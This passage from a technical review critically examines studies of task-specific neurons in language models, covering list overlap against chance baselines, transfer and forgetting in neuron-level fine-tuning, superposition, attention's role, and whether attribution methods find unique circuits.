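Hase and colleagues tested whole layers and short factual statements, so their results may not hold for neurons and tasks. They point out that a successful edit at a suggested location doesn't show whether editing success rises with the strength of the localisation, or whether another location would have worked as well. Leng and Xiong compare the top tenth of the ranking only with random neurons. Training each tenth separately, with its own best learning rate, would show whether the improvement falls with the score throughout the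 ranking. Even if it did, high-scoring neurons might produce more improvement because they are easier to train, since the score also predicts how quickly a neuron can learn. To test this, one would compare neurons that the model relies on for the task before training with neurons that it doesn't, choosing both groups to have equally large weight gradients.

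## Overlap between tasks, transfer and forgetting

Once each task has a list of selected neurons, researchers can count how many neurons two tasks share. Leng and Xiong use this count to explain transfer, where training on one task improves another, and catastrophic forgetting, where training on a new task damages older ones. They argue that transfer grows with the number of shared neurons, and they try to limit forgetting by training only the new task's neurons. Their argument about transfer starts from overlap figures, which mean little unless we know how much unrelated lists would overlap.

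### What chance alone produces

Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. Suppose that a model has N neurons and that two unrelated lists each contain a share p of them. A neuron on one list then has a probability p of being on the other, so the lists have p²N neurons in common. The number on either list is 2pN − p²N, which gives the chance level used earlier:

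p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

The Jaccard overlap expected by chance (the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in either) doesn't depend on the size of the model. It is 5.3 per cent when each list contains 10 per cent of the neurons, and 33 per cent when each contains half of them.

With lists of 10 per cent, Leng and Xiong report an overlap of 20.8 per cent between classification datasets and 12.9 per cent between classification and generation datasets. Both look well above 5.3 per cent. But they do not compare single lists. On each side they combine the lists of three datasets, such as AmazonFood, QQP and MNLI on one side and SST-2, Paws and GPTNLI on the other, and they do not report how large the combined lists are. Chance depends on that size:

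| How the three lists on each side relate | Size of the combined list | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 10% | 5.3% |
| Unrelated | 27.1% | 15.7% |
| No neuron in common | 30% | 17.6% |

The 20.8 per cent is above chance in every row, though perhaps only slightly. The 12.9 per cent is what chance would give if each combined list held 23 per cent of the neurons, so it isn't evidence that classification and generation share neurons. The lists within a group probably overlap more than unrelated lists would, which would put chance below 15.7 per cent.

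Larger lists of neurons give higher overlap figures, but these are no more informative. When each list contains 50 per cent of the neurons, the overlap is 84.5 per cent between classification datasets and 71.5 per cent between classification and generation, but combining three unrelated lists of that size on each side would give 77.8 per cent.

Even the 20.8 per cent may be weak evidence about classification in general, because each of the three training datasets has a test dataset of the same kind, as AmazonFood has SST-2. Measuring the overlap for each pair of datasets would show whether the neurons are shared mainly within these similar pairs or across classification tasks as a whole.

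### Smaller lists and a stricter baseline

Han and colleagues, who compared 46 tasks in four domains, used much smaller lists, for which chance is almost negligible. They also repeated the comparison with larger ones:

| Share of neurons on each list | Chance | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
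| 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

When each list holds 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons, the lists for tasks from different domains overlap 60 times as much as unrelated lists would. In the smallest model, where each list has 1,311 neurons, an overlap of 3.0 per cent means about 76 shared neurons and an overlap of 12.9 per cent means about 300, while unrelated lists would share one or two. The domains' neurons are therefore largely distinct, as Han and colleagues describe them, but far from independent.

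The ratio in the last column falls as the lists grow. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to less specialised neurons entering the lists and partly to the overlap that large lists from the same model must have by chance. The second effect is very small, since subtracting chance overlap from both figures at 5 per cent raises the ratio only from 1.4 to 1.5. Most of the fall must come from neurons that score fairly high on many tasks, so methods that select 5 or 10 per cent of neurons risk including these less specialised ones.

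The formula assumes that selected neurons can come from anywhere in the model, but they tend to come from certain layers. Han and colleagues found the neurons of all four domains concentrated in the same mid-to-late layers. If every list came from the same tenth of the model, the overlap expected by chance when selecting 0.1 per cent of neurons would rise from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent, still far below the observed 3.0 per cent. The problem could be serious for Leng and Xiong's longer lists. If all their selected neurons came from the same half of the model, combining three unrelated lists on each side would give an overlap of 32 per cent, more than the 20.8 per cent they found.

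A better baseline keeps the number of neurons per layer fixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* (2026), a study of networks that turn brain recordings into speech, draws two random sets of neurons from the same layer 1,000 times and reports the average overlap with a 95 per cent interval. The same procedure would work for language models and take almost no computation.

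The overlap between two tasks should also be compared with the overlap between two lists for the same task, which rarely match completely. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, two attribution methods applied to the same task and model produced sets of neurons whose overlap averaged 0.16. A low overlap between two tasks is therefore hard to interpret if the lists come from different methods, or if one method gives unstable lists. Splitting each dataset in half and comparing the lists from the two halves would show how much overlap to expect when the task does not change. Leng and Xiong do not report this comparison.

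### Two incompatible figures in SelectInfer

*SelectInfer* reports an overlap of 24 to 26 per cent between tasks, using lists that each contain 40 per cent of the neurons. If the overlap is the Jaccard index, this is about what chance would produce. If it is the share of one list that also appears on the other, chance is 40 per cent, and the tasks would share fewer neurons than unrelated lists.

Yet the same paper reports an overlap of 68 to 72 per cent between the top 40 per cent of neurons for different tasks. It treats the high figure as proof of a general core of neurons and the low one as proof that each task has its own. The two figures cannot both describe the same lists, whichever measure of overlap is used. A Jaccard index of 25 per cent means that the lists share 40 per cent of their neurons, while an index of 70 per cent means that they share 82 per cent. Even if 70 per cent is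 the shared part of each list, the Jaccard index is 54 per cent, still well above 25 per cent.

The high figure is more plausible, because a neuron that is very active on one kind of text is often active on others too. An overlap so close to chance between lists ranked by activation may be due to an error in matching the neurons. But without a definition of the measure, neither figure is good evidence for task-specific neurons.

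### What shared neurons do

Tasks that share fewer neurons can still affect each other more if the shared neurons have large effects. In Han and colleagues' data, language tasks overlap less than physical tasks do (9.9 against 12.7 per cent), but deactivating one language task's neurons harms performance on the others more (20.4 against 16.0 points).

The overlap between two tasks' sets still broadly predicts how much deactivating one task's set harms the other task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the neuron sets hardly overlap between tasks, except for two tasks made up of science questions from the same benchmark. Deactivating a task's own set lowers its accuracy by 27 to 29 points more than deactivating another task's set does. When the sets consist of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers instead of neurons, they overlap heavily under one attribution method, and the difference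 is only 0.7 points.

Some overlaps are also far too large to be accidental. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* finds neurons that rank in the top 0.5 per cent for all seven of its tasks. If the seven rankings were unrelated, the probability of this for a given neuron would be 0.005⁷, or about 1 in 10¹⁶. In two Gemma models, at least 5 per cent of the selected neurons are shared, but in GPT-OSS-20B the neurons for physical common sense hardly overlap with those for other tasks.

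*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compares the neurons a model uses for grammar tests with and without priming in another language. Deactivating the neurons common to both conditions lowered accuracy more than deactivating neurons found only with priming or random neurons. This doesn't show that sharing makes neurons important, because the neurons with the highest scores are the most likely to appear in both sets. A fair comparison would match shared and unshared neurons by score.

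Tasks can also have information in common without sharing any selected neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* selected small sets of neurons in Gemma 3 4B to detect hallucinated answers on three question datasets. The sets for biomedical questions and for general questions from NQ-Open had no neuron in common, yet detectors built on one dataset's neurons worked to some extent on every other dataset. The selection method favours short lists, so when several neurons carry similar information, it may keep a different one for each dataset. These results show that a detector can transfer between tasks, but they don't test whether what a model learns in training also transfers.

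### Transfer as more neurons are trained

Leng and Xiong tested transfer by training Llama-2-7b on three classification datasets together, or on three generation datasets, and testing it on the other six. They increased the share of neurons listed as sensitive to each task from 10 to 100 per cent. As the share grew, performance on the classification test datasets rose whichever group the model had trained on, but performance on the generation test datasets rose only after training on generation. The overlap between the training and test lists also grew, and Leng and Xiong suggest that this contributed to the transfer.

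This comparison cannot separate the effect of overlap from the effect of training more weights. Selecting a larger share of neurons for each task increases the number of trainable weights. It also increases the overlap between the tasks' neuron lists, even if the tasks have nothing in common, until both lists contain every neuron and overlap completely.

Training on classification did not improve generation at any share of neurons, although the overlap rose from 12.9 to 100 per cent, which contradicts a simple link between overlap and transfer. Training on generation at a 10 per cent share, where the overlap was slightly lower at 11.8 per cent, raised the average accuracy on the classification test datasets from 52.4 to 78.4. Training on other classification datasets, with an overlap of 20.8 per cent, raised it to 80.7, only 2.3 points higher.

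Leng and Xiong acknowledge that overlap does not guarantee transfer, and suggest that generation is harder because it requires several coherent words instead of one label. It may also be that most of the gain on classification comes from learning to follow the instruction and answer in the expected form, which many kinds of training could teach. Otherwise, it is hard to see why training a model to write summaries and science questions would help it so much with paraphrases and inference.

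By contrast, performance on the datasets the model trained on peaked when 70 per cent of the neurons were trainable for classification and 50 per cent for generation, then declined as more were made trainable. When Leng and Xiong trained on one dataset at a time, performance kept rising. This supports their explanation that training on several tasks at once creates interference, but it does not show that the interference happens in the neurons the tasks share.

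### Overlap with the amount of training fixed

Leng and Xiong fixed the share of neurons trained, to remove the effect of their number, and varied how much the trained neurons overlapped with those selected for the test datasets. The table gives the results with 10 per cent of neurons trained, using accuracy for classification and Rouge-L for generation. The last row averages their results for the untrained model on the same test datasets.

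| Overlap with the test datasets' neurons | Classification to classification | Generation to generation | Generation to classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.2 | 31.6 | 78.2 |
| 30% | 81.1 | 32.5 | 78.8 |
| 50% | 81.5 | 32.7 | 79.0 |
| 70% | 82.0 | 32.9 | 79.3 |
| 100% | 82.2 | 33.1 | 79.5 |
| Untrained model | 52.4 | 15.3 | 52.4 |

Leng and Xiong repeated the experiment with 30 and 50 per cent of neurons, and performance never fell as overlap increased in any of the nine series. They do not report drawing the random neurons more than once, but noise alone would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

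But the effect is small. Raising the overlap from 10 to 100 per cent adds 2.0 points in the first column, where the total gain over the untrained model is 29.8 points. Across the three columns, overlap accounts for 5 to 8 per cent of the gain. By comparison, direct training on SST-2, Paws and GPTNLI, one at a time, gave an average of 83.0 with selected neurons and 54.3 with random neurons, a difference of 28.7 points.

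These results are hard to reconcile, and the unclear description of the experiment makes it harder. Leng and Xiong write that they "divide the trained neurons into two sets", one with the test task's neurons and one with the rest, and draw at random from each. They do not make clear whether "the trained neurons" are all those in the model or only those selected for the training datasets.

If the trained neurons in the 10 per cent row were drawn from the whole model, they are close to a random sample. The choice of neurons would then make little difference to transfer, and the random control's 54.3 would probably have another cause, such as an unsuitable learning rate.

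If all the trained neurons came from those selected for the training datasets, there is no conflict with the random control, because every trained neuron has a high score on the training data. But then the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. Neurons that are also on the test list may score higher on the training data too, so the model could learn the training datasets better as overlap rises. The last row also fits this reading only if "overlap" there means something other than the Jaccard index, such as the share of trained neurons that are also on the test list. A Jaccard index of 100 per cent would mean training exactly the neurons on the test list, but the two lists overlap by 20.8 per cent, so if they are equally long, only about a third of the neurons on the test list are also on the training list.

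A useful further control would be to vary the overlap with the neurons of an unrelated dataset, such as XSum, and measure performance on Paws. If performance improved just as much, the gain would come from training neurons that are important in general, not from sharing neurons with Paws.

### Similar weights in different lists

Leng and Xiong also compared the weights of selected neurons in six models, each trained on one dataset with all weights trainable. In each model, they calculated the cosine similarity between the weights of the neurons selected for the training dataset and the weights of those selected for a test dataset. On the classification test datasets, similarity was low in the early layers, rose from a certain depth and fell again near the end. They interpret the rise as the point where the model starts to share knowledge between tasks.

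Models with a higher similarity also tended to do better on the test dataset, with Pearson correlations from 0.79 to 0.97 across the six test datasets. But each correlation was computed from only six models, three trained on classification and three on generation. The difference between the two types of task could produce these correlations even if similarity and transfer had no further link.

Invented numbers show how this can happen:

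| Model trained on | Similarity | Performance on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Classification A | 0.50 | 84 |
| Classification B | 0.55 | 83 |
| Classification C | 0.60 | 82 |
| Generation A | 0.10 | 62 |
| Generation B | 0.15 | 61 |
| Generation C | 0.20 | 60 |

Within each type, models with higher similarity perform worse. The Pearson correlation between similarity and performance across all six models is still 0.96, because the classification models have both higher similarity and higher performance.

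The rank correlations that Leng and Xiong report range from 0.71 to 0.83 and average 0.78, which fits this explanation well. The expected rank correlation would be 0.77 if the three models of one type ranked above the other three on both measures and the order within each type were random. So the results give no sign that similarity predicts transfer beyond what the type of task predicts.

Similarity depends on task type in their data. For the generation test datasets, the rise in the middle layers appeared only after they left out the three models trained on classification. Training on classification also did not improve generation in their earlier experiment, so both similarity and transfer separate the two types for these test datasets. The evidence is weaker for the classification test datasets, where training on generation helped almost as much as training on classification. Correlations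 within each type would settle the question, but they would require many more than three models per type.

### Training one task after another

Neuron-level continuous fine-tuning (NCFT) is the proposed remedy for forgetting. For each new task, it trains only the neurons selected for that task and freezes all other weights. This is meant to keep training on one task from overwriting what the model learned from another, without adding weights to the model.

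The isolation is only partial because the lists overlap. This overlap is supposed to help transfer, but it also means that training on a new task can interfere with earlier ones. If every list contains 10 per cent of the neurons and the lists are unrelated, each new task changes a tenth of an earlier task's neurons. After seven further tasks, only 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, of the first task's neurons are untouched. If the lists overlap more than they would by chance, fewer remain untouched.

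A second version, W-NCFT, changes the weights when the model is used:

1. Represent each task by the average of the model's last-layer features over 1,000 examples.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the current task and every task learned so far.
3. Convert the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function.
4. Multiply each task's neurons by that task's weight and combine the results.

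Taken literally, this weighting favours shared neurons. Suppose the model has learned four tasks, and the current task has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.8 with each of the others. The softmax gives 0.29 to the current task and 0.24 to each of the others. A neuron on all four lists keeps its full weights, but a neuron found only on the current task's list has its weights scaled to 29 per cent. This would weaken the neurons most specific to the task, so the published formula may leave out a rescaling step.

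Leng and Xiong tested both versions on Llama-2-7b, using one benchmark with four text classification tasks and another with eight tasks. The table gives the average accuracy on all tasks after training on the last one, averaged over three task orders:

| Method | Four tasks | Eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Train all weights on each task in turn | 47.1 | 34.6 |
| Train one set of LoRA weights in turn | 53.8 | 47.7 |
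| EPI, with a few private weights per task | 48.4 | 42.6 |
| O-LoRA | 76.1 | 71.6 |
| NCFT | 71.3 | 70.0 |
| W-NCFT | 73.3 | 72.0 |
| A separate model for each task | 77.2 | 84.5 |

O-LoRA trains small added matrices and keeps those of different tasks orthogonal, so that they change the model in different directions. It beats NCFT on both benchmarks and W-NCFT on the first. W-NCFT's lead of 0.4 points on the second is too small to mean much, since its accuracy varies by 3.3 points with the order of the tasks. W-NCFT also requires the identity of the task being performed, or at least examples of it.

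Both versions clearly forget less than training all the weights on each task in turn. But final accuracy can be low either because the model forgot a task or because it never learned it well. Leng and Xiong also divide each task's later accuracy by the accuracy the model reaches when trained on that task alone. This corrects for differences in difficulty between tasks, but not for a method's failure to learn.

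### The right neurons or just fewer of them

Leng and Xiong's continual learning results lack the random-neuron control that they used in their other main experiments. This control matters because freezing most of a model limits forgetting regardless of which neurons remain trainable. Random neurons might protect old tasks better than selected ones, because random sets for different tasks would overlap only by chance, while selected sets probably overlap more. A researcher could also avoid overlap entirely by giving each task its own random neurons. Selection would then be better overall only if it improved learning of the new task enough to outweigh the greater interference.

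*Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind, though for training on one dataset rather than a sequence of tasks. It measures performance on the new data and average performance on three general benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its selection method beat random neurons by 25.4 points on mathematics, 8.9 on dialogue summaries and 9.8 on biomedical instructions. With small amounts of the biomedical data, the full method raised the model's general score from 68.6 to between 70.3 and 70.5, while no run that trained random neurons on that data scored above 63.6. So training few neurons does not in itself prevent forgetting, and the choice of neurons seems to matter, provided that the learning rate also suited the random neurons.

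*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports that training only the parts of a model that contain neurons specialised for one programming language leads to less forgetting than LoRA. LoRA updated more weights in these experiments, so the advantage could come from choosing the right parts or from changing less of the model. Training an equal number of randomly chosen parts would distinguish the two explanations.

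## Whether single neurons are the right thing to score

Even a score that gave the exact effect of removing each neuron, with no error from saturation or curvature, would cover only neurons, and only one at a time. Four objections would therefore remain: one neuron can take part in several unrelated computations, attention also contributes to the model's answers, a neuron can control an answer without storing the knowledge behind it, and different sets of neurons can pass the same test.

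### Three features in two neurons

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to *superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, nearly at right angles to the others. (A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as a plural subject.)

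Suppose that two neurons represent three features. Each feature sets the two activations to its own pair of values:

- Favourable tone: (1, 0)
- Plural subject: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Date: (−0.5, −0.87)

These are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. To detect a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's pair of values and adds the results. The sum is 1 for the feature that is present and −0.5 for each of the other two, and a ReLU turns the negative sums into zero. The network can tell all three features apart as long as only one occurs at a time.

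The table gives the readings for tone, plural and date, in that order:

| Feature present | Intact | Neuron 1 at zero | Neuron 2 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Plural | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0.75, −0.75 | −0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Date | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, −0.75, 0.75 | −0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |

Deactivating neuron 1 erases tone and weakens the other two features by a quarter. Deactivating neuron 2 leaves tone intact, but the network can no longer tell plurals from dates. If each feature served a different task, the two deactivations would produce a double dissociation. Neuron 1 would look specific to tone, and neuron 2 would seem to serve a domain made up of plurals and dates, which are unrelated.

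If we rotate all three directions by 30 degrees, and rotate the later layer's values with them, every reading in the intact network stays the same. But different neurons now look task-specific. The direction for dates becomes (0, −1), so neuron 2 looks specific to dates, and neuron 1 affects only tone and plurals.

The gradient score and deactivation both measure the neurons' effects correctly here. When a plural is present, the two neurons score 0.25 and 0.75 for the plural reading, and removing either one lowers the reading by exactly its score. But superposition casts doubt on calling a neuron "specific", since it can appear to specialise merely because of how the features happen to line up with it.

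Removing a direction instead of a neuron would only partly solve the problem. Removing the plural direction erases plurals, but it also reduces each of the other two readings by a quarter, because the directions are not at right angles. With thousands of neurons, the directions can be much closer to right angles, which makes this side effect smaller.

### Are neurons a worse unit than learned features?

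The rotation makes no difference in the example because nothing there acts on the two neurons separately. In a real feed-forward layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations would change the result. Training may therefore tend to align features with individual neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, and many researchers use it to undo superposition. The test was subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, with sentence beginnings such as "The secretaries near the cars". Arora and colleagues selected the units with the highest scores on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others.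 They used two measures:

- *Faithfulness* is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains when every unit outside the selected set is fixed at its average. It should be 1.
- *Completeness* is the share that remains when the selected units themselves are fixed at their averages. It should be 0.

With about 200 neurons, both measures were nearly perfect, and it took about as many sparse-autoencoder features to reach that level. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, so a 10 per cent cut-off would select more than 200 times as many as this task seems to require. The number of distinct neurons may be lower than 200, because the same neuron at two tokens counts as two units.

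One of the two changes that closed the gap between neurons and learned features was to score the neurons' own activations. Earlier comparisons had measured the output of the feed-forward layer, after the down matrix has mixed the neurons together. The change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This fits the argument about rotation, because no activation function acts on the mixed output entry by entry.

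The second change replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP). RelP holds the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of Swish constant at their values on the current input. The remaining computation is linear except for the product of gate and up values, where multiplying each factor by its gradient counts the product twice. With a gate value of 2 and an up value of 3, the two terms add up to 12, although the product is 6. RelP therefore halves the gradient at that point. It takes one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this test, and its scores led to smaller circuits.

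These results show that a task isn't necessarily spread too thinly over neurons to find, but they don't show that each neuron has only one function. One neuron in the agreement circuit activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The automatic description of another mentions chemical production, which gives no sign of a neuron devoted to grammar, though such descriptions can be wrong. When Arora and colleagues traced circuits for other tasks, their raw lists also included 12 neurons that appeared on every dataset and at many token positions, much like the invented neuron for English. They removed these neurons by hand.

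The test also covers an easy case, since agreement is a simple task and the two sentences in each pair differ only in grammatical number. Arora and colleagues got similar results, though, when they scored neurons against zero instead of a contrasting sentence. In two Gemma models, where they used integrated gradients, neurons came close to the learned features.

A benchmark supports the same ranking for a different kind of unit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested whether researchers can find the part of a model that represents a given variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. They copied the candidate part from a run on another input and checked whether the answer changed as it should if that part held the variable. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers:

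| Variable | Learned directions | Single dimensions | Sparse-autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option, colour questions | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the correct option, science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Carried digit in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

Single dimensions beat the features of sparse autoencoders in every row, but learned directions did better still. This is evidence for superposition, since a direction can combine many dimensions. However, the comparison isn't quite fair to neurons. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any dimension of a hidden vector, and the ones they tested came from the residual stream, where no activation function acts on single dimensions. The learned directions also had an advantage, because training fitted them to the variable being tested.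 The same method overfitted to narrow sets of sentences in the study of filler-gap dependencies.

### The part that attention plays

Only attention can bring information from one sentence to another, so feed-forward neurons alone cannot perform tasks such as paraphrase detection. Leng and Xiong, Song and colleagues, and Han and colleagues score only these neurons. The gradients pass through the attention blocks, so a neuron's score includes its effects through later attention heads, but the three papers do not score the heads themselves.

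Attention matters to some tasks. For example, removing five heads badly hurt performance on the word problems in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. In another well-studied case, GPT-2 should complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", and four attention heads make the repeated name, "John", less likely. Mueller and colleagues matched whole heads to the information they carry. In the best match, three heads carried the position of the repeated name and one carried the name itself. Directions within the heads fitted better than whole heads.

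Even so, a single percentage for attention's share of a task would be hard to interpret. If an attention head compares two sentences and a later neuron turns the result into a label, removing either the head or the neuron reduces the model to guessing, so each would seem to account for the whole task.

The 200 agreement neurons show how a test can miss attention's contribution. Arora and colleagues measure faithfulness by setting the other neurons to their averages while the attention blocks keep running. A score of zero corresponds to the model with *all* neurons at their averages. Suppose the preference for the right verb is 5 in the intact model and still 2 with all neurons at their averages, because attention carries the plural from the noun to the end of the sentence. The 200 neurons then need to restore only the remaining 3 to be perfectly faithful. So the result means that they do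 nearly everything that feed-forward neurons do for this task, but it doesn't measure how much of the task that is.

The score and the deactivation test remain valid even if attention heads also contribute, because if removing neurons lowers accuracy, the task needs them. But scoring only neurons limits claims about how specific they are to a task. Two tasks could look independent because they use separate neurons, even though they rely on the same heads. Tasks could also share neurons but use different heads. Scoring both neurons and heads, as the study of legal reasoning did, would address this, provided that neurons are compared with random neurons and heads with random heads.

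### Control without knowledge

Dai and colleagues could change the probability BERT assigned to a fact by manipulating that fact's knowledge neurons. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked whether this means the neurons hold the fact. They applied the same method to grammar, where it is easier to say exactly what a neuron should do.

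In the sentence "Carl cures those horses", the determiner "those" has to agree with "horses". Niu and colleagues ran the search on 283 combinations of a determiner and a noun, each in 1,000 sentences. It kept returning the same two neurons. One appeared in 93 per cent of the combinations with "this" and 75 per cent with "that", and the other appeared in all the combinations with "these" or "those".

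Niu and colleagues concluded that the second neuron follows how often words occur together, not the rule of agreement. Setting it to zero made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely and most singular ones more likely, including words not used in the search. By the standards of the task studies, this makes it look like a neuron for the plural. But "scattered" also became less likely, and that word can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", though it is more common before plurals.

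Deactivation shifted the probabilities, but it reversed the model's choice between the right and the wrong determiner in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. For facts, the paper cites earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.7 and 47.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues, like Hase and colleagues, tested the editing method ROME. Over 96 per cent of its edits succeeded, but they did not carry over to equivalent statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still called Rome the capital of Italy when continuing a sentence about it. An edited model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues therefore say that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

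Later work answers parts of this critique. The weak effect on answers may have come from changing only two neurons, since fixing about 200 at their averages removed nearly all of the feed-forward contribution to agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies differ in model, type of agreement and measure, though, so the number of neurons may not be the whole explanation. Niu and colleagues also suggested that grammar and facts depend on the same mechanism, partly because both sets of neurons were in BERT's top layers. In the larger models of Han and colleagues, language and reasoning neurons were concentrated in the same layers too, but most of the neurons were different. Sharing layers is therefore weak evidence for sharing a mechanism. (Their 46 tasks have no separate domain for recalling facts, so they do not test the suggestion directly.)

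The distinction between controlling an answer and holding knowledge has held up better. Arora and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" By changing the activation of a single neuron, they could in most cases make the state ("Texas") the most likely answer instead of its capital ("Austin"). A researcher who measured only accuracy on capitals would find that the task depends on this neuron, and might call it a neuron for knowledge of capitals. But the same neuron affects the answer whatever the state, so it probably determines what kind of answer the model gives, and it need not contain the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

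A different group of neurons, which Arora and colleagues labelled "Texas", behaved more like a store of information about the question. Suppressing it made the model name the capital of some other state. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they picked the groups by hand from a circuit of 257 neurons and chose a multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group. Still, the two interventions would lower accuracy in the same way, and can be distinguished only by which wrong answers the model gives.

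This objection is that the effect of deactivating neurons may not show what those neurons do, even if the score is sound and the effect is real. Most task studies cannot check this because they report only accuracy or Rouge-L.

### Many sets that pass the same test

Suppose that six neurons each add 1 to the margin by which the model prefers the right answer, and the rest of the model subtracts 2.5, leaving a margin of 3.5. Keeping any three of the six is enough for the right answer. There are 20 such sets of three, and some pairs of them have no neuron in common. Removing any of the 15 sets of four produces the wrong answer. All six neurons have the same score, so small differences in the data would decide which ones a method selects. Whichever set it selects would pass the test and appear to be *the* neurons for the task.

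Attribution methods can return different sets, as the two in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* did. Zhang and Wang cite Méloux and colleagues, who documented how the results of attribution patching change with the prompt and the method's settings.

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues shows how well different methods do on the same test. It works with circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, not of neurons. For each method, Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model's connections, and measure how far faithfulness is from 1 across these sizes. Zero is the best score. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with a row for RelP that Arora and colleagues added later:

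| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Colour questions | Easy science | Hard science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, blended inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients, blended activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
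| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients, whole components | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

Mueller and colleagues rank integrated gradients with blended inputs first overall across models and tasks, but its advantage depends on the model. On the names task in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, it scored 0.02 and attribution patching scored 0.15, where lower is better. In Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching has the better average. Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method on the benchmark, although it is level with attribution patching in their own averages.

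The methods in the last two rows score components rather than the connections between them, which is closer to how the task studies rank neurons. They do poorly partly because adding a component to a circuit also adds all its outgoing connections, so the circuit reaches a given size with far fewer components. Their poor results therefore don't mean that ranking neurons works badly.

On the names task, four methods score 0.01, so their circuits reproduce the model's behaviour about equally well, though the circuits themselves may still differ. To check whether methods find the right circuit, Mueller and colleagues trained a small model whose true circuit they knew. They measured how well each method separated that circuit's connections from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method, integrated gradients with blended activations, reached 0.81. But it was among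 the weaker methods for Llama's science questions, so the method that best identifies a known circuit doesn't necessarily produce the most faithful circuits elsewhere.

Surprisingly, exact measurement did not reliably help. Mueller and colleagues also patched connections one at a time, which gives the true effect that attribution patching only estimates. In GPT-2 this scored 0.02 on the names task (lower is better), the best result. In Qwen2.5-0.5B it scored 0.49, much worse than the estimate's 0.15. On the model with the known circuit, where higher is better, it scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores. They used fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow, which may explain part of its poor results. They also point out that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

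That explanation implies a limit on what any improvement to the gradient score can achieve. Zhang and Wang note that their second-order correction leaves out interactions between components, because the number of calculations needed to measure them grows with the square of the number of components, and Llama-2-7b has about 62 billion pairs of neurons. Considering many units together doesn't guarantee success either. One method in the benchmark learns which connections to keep by training on all of them at once, and it did not come first.

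Non-uniqueness weakens the deactivation test, though it doesn't make a neuron's score wrong. Passing the test shows that a set of neurons matters, but not that it is the only set that does, or the best one. Non-uniqueness also weakens the claim that the neurons are specific to a task. If a model has 15 sets whose removal breaks sentiment classification, some may overlap with the neurons for arithmetic and others may not, and a single reported list doesn't show which kind was found.

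### Networks that have learned nothing

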